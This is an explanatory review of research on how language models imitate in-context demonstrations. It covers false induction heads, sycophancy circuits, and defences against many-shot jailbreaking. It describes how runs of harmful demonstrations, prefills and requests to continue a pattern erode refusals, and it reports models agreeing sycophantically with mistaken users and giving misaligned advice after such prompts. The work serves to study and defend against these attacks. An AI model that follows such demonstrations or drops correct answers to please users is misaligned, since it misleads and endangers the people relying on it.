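To see where the wrong answers come from, Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It takes the conversion from residual stream to token scores, which a model normally makes after its last layer, and applies it after an earlier one:

scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens. The method needs no extra training. It shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers, but it misses information that is not yet in the form of a predicted token.

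In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or swapped labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what the researchers called the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. On nearly every dataset, using only GPT-J's first 16 layers gave better answers after swapped labels than using the whole model, an effect the researchers called overthinking.

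They then set the outputs of all the late attention heads to zero and left the late MLPs in place. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Swapped labels, intact | Swapped labels, late heads off | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
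| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late MLPs instead had almost no effect, so the late heads seem to be responsible for the overthinking. But in GPT-NeoX, the largest model, zeroing the late heads did not help. The choice of layer may explain this, because stopping GPT-NeoX a few layers earlier did improve its answers on most datasets. The wording of the prompt also matters, since GPT-J's accuracy on one set of film reviews rose and then fell with only 10 of 15 prompt formats.

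### Five heads in GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues suspected that particular late heads attend to the wrong labels of similar demonstrations and make those labels more likely. They called these false induction heads. To find them, they scored each head on the toy dataset with swapped labels:

score = attention to labels of same-class demonstrations − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

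Suppose there are three classes and the new word is "beet". A head that gives 60% of its attention to the labels that follow other vegetables and 10% to the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.1/2, or 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common labels scores zero.

The researchers zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 other datasets. This shrank the gap between accuracy after correct labels and accuracy after swapped labels by 38.9% on average, while accuracy after correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads had little effect on the gap and sometimes widened it. The five highest-scoring heads also passed a copying test on the toy dataset, strongly favouring the swapped label over the correct one.

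This is good evidence that a few heads contribute to the copying, and that heads chosen on one simple task matter on many others. But if the original gap was 28 points, about 17 remained after the ablation. When only half the labels were wrong, the ablation closed 15% of the gap.

Removing the heads also had drawbacks that the averages don't show. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, the gap shrank by 28.6%, but accuracy after correct labels fell by 6 points. A gap can shrink because the model does worse after correct demonstrations. If the original gap on Ethos was 21 points or less, removing the heads did not improve accuracy after swapped labels.

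These were also familiar tasks that a model doesn't have to learn from the prompt, so GPT-J's accuracy after correct labels is weak evidence of whether it could still learn something new from demonstrations.

### Learning that 3 + 3 = 7

A model has to learn off-by-one addition from the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. Ordinary addition gives 6, but the pattern in the examples gives 7. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, followed the pattern more often when given more examples, and the best two were nearly perfect after eight. The researchers made sure that the off-by-one answer had not appeared earlier in the prompt, so a model couldn't succeed just by copying it.

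The researchers traced the behaviour in Gemma-2-9B with path patching, which measures how one component affects another along a single route. The method needs two prompts, and they used one with ordinary sums and one with off-by-one sums. To test whether head A affects the answer through head B, they reran the off-by-one prompt with A's output replaced by its output on the ordinary prompt, and let only B receive the change. If the answer moved from the off-by-one result, such as 7, back towards the ordinary result, 6, the route from A to B carried part of the "+1". If they had not limited the change to B, it would have affected every component that uses A's output, and they couldn't have told which route mattered.

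The size of the effect is

effect = [F(patched) − F(off-by-one)] / [F(off-by-one) − F(ordinary)]

where F is the score of the ordinary answer minus the score of the off-by-one answer. An effect of −100% means that the model has gone all the way back to ordinary addition. In Gemma, F averaged about 7.2 on ordinary prompts and −1.3 on off-by-one prompts, so a patch that raised it from −1.3 to 1.0 would have an effect of −27%. One head in layer 39 had an effect of that size by itself.

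Ye and colleagues worked backwards from the answer and found three groups of heads. In their interpretation, the process starts inside the examples. By the "=" in "1+1=", the model has computed 2 and predicts it next, but the prompt has 3. At the 3, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and record the mismatch. The same happens at the 5 in "2+2=5".

At the final "=", the model has computed the ordinary answer, 6. Then six function induction heads attend to the 3 and the 5, read what the previous-token heads wrote there, and add "+1" to the residual stream. Consolidation heads in the last two layers help determine the final answer, but their role is less clear because some push the output toward the ordinary answer and others toward the shifted one.

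The arrangement resembles an induction circuit, but it copies a change to the answer instead of a token. No head carries the whole change. One promotes the number just above the ordinary answer, another suppresses the number just below it, and a third promotes all larger digits. Together, the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones pushed the answer up by one when the researchers added them to a prompt that only repeated numbers, such as "2=2, 3=".

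Judged only as a way to stop a model from copying falsehoods, disabling the six heads worked completely. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads changed very little.

### What else those heads do

The same six heads are also important for legitimate tasks. In a Caesar cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of two, "c" becomes "e". Disabling the six heads reduced Gemma's accuracy on this cipher to 36%, and disabling the three weaker ones as well reduced it to zero. The heads were also important when the task in the prompt was to give the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice test.

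The evidence from base-8 addition is weaker. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. Gemma seems to do the ordinary sum first and then occasionally correct it. Ye and colleagues tested three kinds of sums, 100 of each.

| Correction to the ordinary sum | Example in base 8 | Correct, all heads | Correct, six heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% | 100% |
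| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 14% | 0% |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50 | 16% | 0% |

Averaged over the three kinds, accuracy falls from 41% to 33%. The heads help, but Gemma was bad at this task to begin with, and the heads sometimes changed sums that were already right.

Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing false induction heads or function induction heads to make a model more truthful could remove useful abilities. The cipher result supports this well. But in the cipher and base-8 experiments, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on the ordinary version of the task, such as a cipher that leaves every letter unchanged, instead of zeroing it. This removes the shift and keeps whatever else the head does, so permanently zeroing the heads might do more damage.

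### Why the two results are compatible

The studies used different models and heads, with no tasks in common. Ye and colleagues suggest that in both cases the model first works out its usual answer, such as a news topic or a sum, and then changes it in the way that the examples show. If so, disabling the heads responsible for that change should hurt performance a lot when the prompt sets an unfamiliar task, but only a little when the usual answer is already right, as it mostly was in the tests with correct labels.

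Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration's sentence into the position of its label. Later heads, called readers, find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. The same types of head do this whether the labels are invented ("foo" and "bar"), meaningful ("animal" and "food"), or meaningful but swapped.

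Gao and Gao measured a model's preference for the label that the demonstrations called for, as a difference in log-probability. In Qwen3-4B this margin was 5.40 with meaningful labels and 0.35 with the same labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins, about 2.87, is the part due to following the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.52, is the part due to the labels' meanings.

Suppose an ablation removed the first part completely and left the second alone. The model would lose its ability to learn labels from examples. With "foo" and "bar", whose meanings are unrelated to the task, the margin would fall from 1.62 to about zero. Tests on familiar tasks would hardly show this loss. With correct labels the margin would still be 2.52, so the model would favour the right answer by about 12 to 1. With swapped labels it would be −2.52, and the model would ignore the false demonstrations.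 Judged by these two results alone, the ablation would seem to separate harmful from useful learning very well.

Zeroing five heads in GPT-J didn't remove all learning from demonstrations, and no real ablation does. A better test of what the model loses would zero the same five heads and measure how well GPT-J learns invented labels or a cipher. Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one experiment, but they used it to study predictions layer by layer, not to measure what the model loses when heads are removed.

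### "False" or "not what the model expected"

If some heads responded only to false demonstrations, developers could remove them without this drawback. The score used to identify the false induction heads does not show that they respond this way. It rises with attention to the labels of same-class demonstrations, whether those labels are true or false, so a head that always copied such labels would score just as high. Halawi and colleagues suggested that the heads appear in late layers because earlier layers have not yet computed whether a demonstration is correct. But a head that copies both true and false labels needs only the class of each demonstration, which may also take several layers to compute.

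When the researchers swapped the labels, stopping GPT-J early gave better-than-chance accuracy if the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not if they were "A" and "B". They concluded that the truth of the labels matters and that the model isn't just learning arbitrary new names. The result shows that the model has expectations about meaningful labels, but not that the heads which later override those expectations can recognise a falsehood.

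Function induction heads fit the idea of a departure from the expected answer better. Their output depends on the size of the change, and one of them contributes mainly to shifts of two. A signal that only meant "false" could not make the model answer 7 instead of 8. The heads are also active during ordinary addition, where together they slightly favour the correct sum.

Other heads do seem to carry something closer to "this is wrong". *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and for heads whose output differed most between users' correct and mistaken opinions. In 12 models, 40 to 87% of the top heads were the same for both. When the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B were silenced, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%.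 Removing these heads makes imitation worse because they help the model resist falsehoods.

Even here, the signal may track what the model disbelieves rather than what is false, since the two coincide on any fact the model knows. Gemma got about 30% of the factual judgements wrong, and researchers could use those cases to distinguish the two. If the signal depends on the model's beliefs, it should be weak for false statements that the model accepts and strong for true ones that it rejects. Strengthening it would then make the model resist true statements that contradict its beliefs, as well as false ones.

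*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a related test for heads that appear to suppress the copying of false statements. The researchers put the true statement in the prompt and strengthen the heads. Performance should fall if the heads suppress copying in general, but not if they suppress only the copying of false statements.

### Selective removal in newer and larger models

Removing heads did not help in a harder version of the false-label experiment. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0 and 12%. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, zeroing the heads that most favoured the repeated label did not reduce the error, and it lowered accuracy after balanced demonstrations.

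Yet when Liu gave four of the model's 128 heads the outputs they produce on a balanced prompt, the model recovered about 88% of the probability it had lost on the right answer. A few heads can therefore supply the correct information, but the model can still reach the wrong label in other ways after the heads that seem to cause the error are removed, much as backup heads continued the copying in GPT-2.

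Liu also argues that false induction heads can't be the whole explanation. When the demonstrations used a mixture of five nonsense labels, so that there was no single wrong label to copy, the models still put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". However, one head can attend to several labels at once and make all of them more likely, so copying could still produce this result.

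Removal worked better against sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some heads in the earlier layers brought in the user's opinion, and later heads retrieved whichever answer the model was about to give, right or wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, more heads brought in the user's opinion.

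This suggests a better target than the heads that produce the final answer, since those also produce correct answers. But Chen and colleagues chose questions that the models could already answer and paired them with mistaken opinions. Their measure of what the model loses when the heads are removed therefore has the same gap as the one for GPT-J. A model without its opinion heads might also ignore a user who supplies a correct fact that it doesn't know. The heads are also specific to stated opinions, since a largely different set was involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?"

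Removal is probably harder in larger models. Gao and Gao compared four Qwen3 models and found that the margin for following swapped labels rose from about zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 at 8 billion. Over the same range, the strongest reader's contribution fell from 22% to 15% of the total margin. The 4-billion-parameter model had about 90 readers, and none of them was necessary by itself.

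Pandey tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but studied heads that resist falsehoods rather than heads that copy them. At 70 billion parameters, disabling the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, even though Llama-3.1-70B had 57 of them. Removing a single direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. In models of that size, intervening on the residual stream may therefore be more likely to work than disabling heads, but it would need the same tests on unfamiliar tasks.

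## Fine-tuning a model to resist harmful demonstrations

Enough harmful demonstrations in a prompt can make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Developers can train the whole model to resist such demonstrations instead of removing heads. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way. The fine-tuned model rarely followed the bad examples, and it could still learn a harmless task from good ones.

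### How fast reluctance erodes

The researchers measured a model's reluctance to give a particular bad answer as its average loss on that answer's tokens. A reluctance of 1 means those tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.37, and a reluctance of 2 means 0.14. This measure can show that a model's resistance is weakening even while it still refuses every time.

Reluctance tends to fall as a power of the number of demonstrations, n:

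reluctance = A × n^(−α)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line:

log(reluctance) = log A − α × log n

The intercept, log A, is the model's initial resistance, measured after one demonstration. The slope, −α, is how fast further demonstrations reduce that resistance. They correspond roughly to the prior and the rate in the earlier Bayesian example.

Every doubling of the number of demonstrations multiplies reluctance by the same factor. Suppose a model begins to give bad answers when its reluctance drops to 1. The table shows how many demonstrations it would take to reach that point.

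| Starting reluctance | Factor per doubling | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | About 96 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | About 415 |
| 2 | 0.95 | About 11,700 |
| 2 | 1 | Never reaches 1 |

Raising the model's starting reluctance by a quarter means it takes about four times as many demonstrations to overcome. That may be enough for a model with a short context window, but a million-token window holds 125 times as many demonstrations as an 8,000-token one, so longer contexts can easily fit the extra ones. Halving the rate at which demonstrations erode the reluctance helps far more.

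Earlier researchers had found that both ordinary safety training and training aimed at this weakness moved only the intercept. Models became more reluctant at the start, but each further demonstration did about as much damage as before. The researchers also found that useful in-context learning follows the same kind of curve as harmful in-context learning, which suggested that the two might share a mechanism and be hard to separate, as one would expect from Millière's fourth premise.

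### Training on recoveries

Ackerman and Panickssery used about 4,000 training examples. Some were recoveries, in which the assistant gives a good final answer after many bad demonstrations in the prompt. In those demonstrations, the assistant either answers harmful questions or insults the user. The loss on the recoveries covered only the final answer, so the training did not reward the model for producing the bad ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations about science and everyday subjects, and a small set of number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to protect in-context learning.

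They also tested a filter that strips the markers of who is speaking from the user's text. The company running a model can apply the filter without any training, but it doesn't help with models that people download and run themselves.

The four test sets were three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults. The insults and one set of harmful requests came from the same sources as the training data, but none of the test examples were used in training. The other two sets came from new sources. The table gives the slope, which is the change in the logarithm of reluctance for each doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means that reluctance falls as demonstrations are added.

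| Test set | Before training, with filter | After training, with filter | After training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Without the filter, the original model's slopes were even steeper on the three sets of harmful requests and about the same on insults. So fine-tuning changed the slope as well as the intercept. It stopped the erosion on three of the sets, including the two from new sources, and reduced the slope on the first set by about 40% with the filter on.

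The positive slopes mean that additional bad demonstrations made the model more reluctant. A model that had learned to ignore demonstrations would have a slope of zero, so this one may have learned to treat a run of bad answers as a sign to refuse. If so, its resistance could depend on recognising the kinds of bad demonstration it saw in training. The results on new sources are encouraging, but those sources also consisted of harmful requests.

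### The answers themselves

The researchers then had the models write answers to the longest prompts tested, which contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third source. Two AI judges decided whether each of 100 answers per set was appropriate. The table gives the average of the two judges' percentages.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Original, with filter | Fine-tuned, with filter |
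|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | 55 | 98 | 99 | 97.5 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78.5 | 96 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 98.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |

The fine-tuned model gave appropriate answers at least 96% of the time on every set. The filter alone did as well on harmful requests but not on insults, the set where the original model gave the fewest appropriate answers. Without the filter, the original model answered appropriately on the insults set 98% of the time with no demonstrations, 58% with four and 3.5% with 48.

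The reluctance scores don't predict these results well across test sets. With the filter on, the original model ended up much more reluctant to give the specific insults in the test than the specific harmful answers, yet it insulted users far more often than it gave harmful answers. The score covers only one of the many ways to insult someone. Slopes are therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but they can't replace reading the answers.

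It is unclear why this training changed the slope when earlier training had not. One possible reason is that the earlier training used at most ten demonstrations per example, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to several dozen, about as many as in their tests. A model trained on only a few demonstrations at a time may not learn how to handle many. But the two groups also used different models and training data, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

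### Other methods the researchers tried

In a second version of the training, the loss also covered some of the bad answers in the prompt. This flattened the slopes very well, which fits the earlier Bayesian argument that training can change the rate by changing what text the well-behaved component predicts in the prompt. The model's written answers also looked good, but Ackerman and Panickssery judged the method too dangerous to pursue because the model might be learning the bad behaviour.

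They also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Some of their vectors represented the difference between the user's text and the assistant's. They varied the layer and the strength, but every version either had too little effect on harmful imitation or disrupted normal in-context processing. Training the model with the vectors in place was no more reliable than fine-tuning alone.

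In this model, a small change to all the weights could apparently separate harmful imitation from useful learning, which a simple change to the internal values could not do. Fine-tuning can make the response depend on a combination of features, such as a harmful request and a run of bad answers, whereas a fixed vector affects every text in much the same way.

### What the model kept

The main check on in-context learning was a parity task. Each example paired 16 ones and zeros with a corresponding sequence of 16 "evens" and "odds". The prompt contained between 1 and 64 examples and no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule. The original model improved with more examples, up to a point, and the fine-tuned model did just as well.

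This is a better test than the familiar classification tasks that Halawi and colleagues used, because a model can't do it from memory. But it is only one task, and it resembles the number puzzles in the training data. The result shows that fine-tuning can preserve a kind of learning when the training set includes examples meant to protect it. It is little evidence of whether the model can still learn invented labels, ciphers, unusual writing styles or new meanings for common words, any of which a user might reasonably teach by example.

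Fine-tuning could also have caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The researchers tested both models on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that looked harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original, and at least as many of the harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation and following instructions, did not fall.

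In long, harmless conversations, however, judges who saw answers from both models side by side preferred the original model's. In the published examples, the fine-tuned model tended to write a plain paragraph where the original gave a detailed list. The researchers suspected that more varied conversations in the training data would fix this.

When the judges rated each answer separately, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original was not statistically significant. On the most varied set of conversations, one judge rated 88% of the fine-tuned model's answers appropriate, compared with 93% of the original's. The other judge rated 69% of the fine-tuned model's answers appropriate, compared with 78%. The margins of error include drops of 13 points for the first judge and 21 for the second, so these results don't rule out a real decline in quality.

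### How far the separation goes

One training run nearly eliminated the model's imitation of harmful demonstrations, and the model still learned a new task from examples as well as before. This is the most direct evidence so far that developers can weaken harmful in-context learning without weakening the useful kind.

One important limit of this result is that Ackerman and Panickssery only tested prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful requests, where the slope stayed negative, they estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers after about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. This is four times the longest prompt they tested but well within the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts, so the fine-tuned model may still be vulnerable to longer prompts.

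The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on where the failures begin. The researchers assumed they begin at a reluctance of about 1, which is 0 on the logarithmic scale. Yet with the filter on, the original model finished at −0.06 and still answered appropriately 99% of the time. If the failures began at −0.06, a slope of −0.013 would allow about 24 times as many demonstrations. Testing longer prompts could settle the matter. The earlier work found that slopes stayed constant into the hundreds of demonstrations, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggested that training on longer examples might help if the slopes did not stay constant.

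The tests also left out adaptive attacks, in which a determined attacker repeatedly changes the demonstrations to find the ones that the fine-tuned model handles worst. The training covered only harmful requests and insults, so it might not affect false labels, wrong arithmetic or reckless actions by an agent, where the wording may give no reason to refuse.

Other fine-tuning methods have had larger side effects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a method called MUSE in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). It reduced the rate of harmful answers after many harmful demonstrations from 63.5% to 25% in the same Llama model, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one benchmark. How well fine-tuning balances resistance to harmful demonstrations with answering harmless requests therefore seems to depend on the training data and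 method.

### Adding one safe demonstration

Chen and colleagues proposed SafeEnd, a defence that requires no training. It adds one fixed demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, between the user's request and the model's answer. The model learns in context from this refusal, which is meant to counteract what it learns from harmful demonstrations.

The table shows the percentage of answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that an AI classifier judged harmful when the prompt contained many harmful demonstrations.

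| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations produced some of these figures. It gives 39.5% as Qwen's result for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 256 in another. SafeEnd makes a large difference in either case. With SafeEnd, the rate stayed at about 4% or less in four models as the number of demonstrations rose from 32 to 256. In every model tested, the defence also reduced to zero the success rate of two attacks that work gradually over a conversation.

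The effect of the safe demonstration depended heavily on its position. Without SafeEnd, the Llama model gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time. The same safe demonstration reduced this to 58% at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The model therefore does not give every demonstration equal weight, and one recent example can evidently outweigh dozens of older ones.

Chen and colleagues explain both the weakness and the defence with the theory that in-context learning works like fine-tuning. As they added harmful demonstrations, the model's internal representation of a given harmful request moved steadily away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. They argue that each demonstration acts like a small training step, and that the safe one acts like a step in the opposite direction.

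The observation that the representation moves is useful, but the explanation has gaps. The derivation shows what a small training step would do to the representation and assumes that reading the demonstrations amounts to such a step. It also describes the safe demonstration as moving the representation of the user's request back, which is impossible because the demonstration comes after the request and attention doesn't read from later positions. The safe demonstration can affect only what the model computes afterwards. SafeEnd could work because the model tends to continue the most recent pattern, without anything resembling gradient descent.

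The measured side effects were small. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a request with 64 demonstrations. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its scores on two long-document tests fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Across the four models, no score on a long-document test fell by more than 0.7 points. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests hardly changed, while Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one benchmark and by less than half a point on another.

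None of these tests measured how much a model gains from useful demonstrations, which is needed to judge whether the useful and harmful forms of in-context learning can be separated. Since the last demonstration in a prompt has so much influence, an unrelated refusal there might interfere with a labelling scheme or output format the user has just taught. The parity task would be an easy first check for this.

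SafeEnd also doesn't change how the model itself responds to harmful demonstrations, so the protection disappears if someone runs the model without it. Chen and colleagues say it may not replace training where developers need stronger guarantees, and call for tests against attackers who adapt. An attacker who knows that the same text always comes last might be able to prepare for it.

### Resistance in newer models

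Developers report improvements on related measures in their 2026 models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The improvement extends to longer trajectories (sequences of the model's actions and messages), and OpenAI attributes it partly to new safety training techniques. A flatter slope would produce this result, but so would a higher intercept if the tests were too short to overcome the model's greater initial reluctance. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to plot reluctance against the number of demonstrations, up to the full length of the context window.

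Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to misuse overall than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer. These differ from harmful demonstrations, but they also work through text already in the context.

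## The same harmful text as a demonstration and as a document

Developers can change how a model responds to bad examples by fine-tuning it or by presenting the same text differently in the prompt. An application may build a prompt from worked examples, retrieved documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the output of tools such as search engines, and the same harmful passage can appear as any of these. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a set of harmful answers fixed and varied only their presentation. In one Gemini model, the answers had a large effect when presented as demonstrations and almost none when presented as documents.

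### Emergent misalignment in context

The harm in these experiments is emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up bad behaviour on one narrow subject starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original example, in which a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

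It can also happen without any change to the weights. A few examples of reckless financial advice in a prompt can lead a model to give reckless advice about loneliness. Liu and colleagues credit this finding to Afonin and colleagues, who explained it as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context. Instructing the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

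Weakening exact copying would probably not prevent this, because a set of financial tips doesn't contain an answer about loneliness.

### Eight answers, two presentations

Each prompt contained eight harmful answers on one subject, either risky finance or extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the user question it responded to, and the prompt ended with a new question for the assistant to answer. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the original questions.

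The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions for each set under each presentation, giving 640 answers per condition. Most of the questions had nothing to do with the examples, but some touched on money or physical danger, so the researchers also analysed a stricter subset of 35 that left out anything close to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute distress.

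Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Subject and questions | Demonstrations | Documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 |
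| Finance, strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Sports, all 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Sports, strict 35 | 31.4 | 1.4 | 30.0 |

For example, one question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home to force complete immersion. After the documents, it said that loneliness was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

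The difference was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points, so the effect didn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. If presentation made no difference, the chance of all ten sets differing in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024, about 0.2%. The effect also held when people judged the answers instead of the AI. Two people labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from, and a third settled their few disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the demonstration answers misaligned in finance and 26.3% in sports, compared with 0% and 1.3% of the document answers.

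The effect depended on the subject. Demonstrations of false beliefs produced a gap of 16.4 points, while bad medical advice had little effect (4.7%) even when presented as demonstrations.

The researchers then tried 35 new questions, chosen from sets designed to bring out bad traits, with four prompt formats. The gaps were larger, at 51 to 68 points. Documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of subject and format, but in the eighth, where the sports advice appeared as a plain transcript, 11.4% of answers were misaligned. So presenting text as a document doesn't always prevent imitation.

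### The invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout, the heading above the text and the open slot at the end. To find out which of these matters, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 responses to each.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|
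| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once the text had a label giving its purpose. Presenting the text as a document no longer gave any protection when the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same manner.

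Asking a model to continue a text might make its answers worse, whether the text is harmful or safe. To check, the researchers wrote safe advice on the same subjects, each piece within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, and ran all four combinations on the 35 strict questions.

| Content | Request to continue | Finance (% misaligned) | Sports (% misaligned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
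| Harmful | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Harmful content alone did almost nothing, and neither did the request alone. The size of the interaction is

(harmful with request − harmful without) − (safe with request − safe without)

For finance this is (54.3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 54.3 points, and for sports it is (54.3 − 1.4) − (0 − 0) = 52.9 points.

However, any model that follows instructions would produce this pattern, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because continuing a text is harmful only when the text is harmful. The comparison with the four prompt formats is better evidence about in-context learning, since none of those prompts included an instruction to imitate anything.

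Gemini probably didn't learn its bad behaviour from the examples, either. In the finance version of the experiment, 68.8% of responses were misaligned when the prompt described a misaligned character without giving examples, compared with 41.4% when it gave demonstrations. Gemini could evidently already answer this way, so the examples only had to indicate which character to play. This existing ability supports Millière's premise that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place.

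Two financial demonstrations were enough to make 40.6% of the model's coherent responses misaligned. The share was 39.7% after eight demonstrations but only 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common. This reverses the usual pattern, in which more harmful demonstrations make a model less likely to refuse. The researchers used only one set of examples at each length, so the particular examples may explain some of the decline. Still, a safety test that used only long runs of bad examples could miss most of the misalignment.

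The request to continue also mattered when a search system chose the documents. The researchers built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, retrieved eight for each question, and used the same eight with and without the request. On questions about the documents' own subject, the request raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The spread to unrelated subjects was weaker. On the full set of 64 questions, the finance documents led to 7 misaligned answers out of 256 with the request and none without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

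### Who appears to have written the text

Each message a chat model receives has a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, that marks its source. Liu and colleagues placed the same harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a tool's output. They asked the new questions with or without a request to continue the pattern. The table shows the percentage of the 105 answers in each cell that were misaligned.

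| Model and subject | Assistant's turns, no request | Assistant's turns, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini followed the request wherever the answers came from. Grok followed it when the answers looked like its own earlier behaviour, but rarely when they came from a tool. The evidence for this difference within Grok is only suggestive, because it rests on three sets of examples and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

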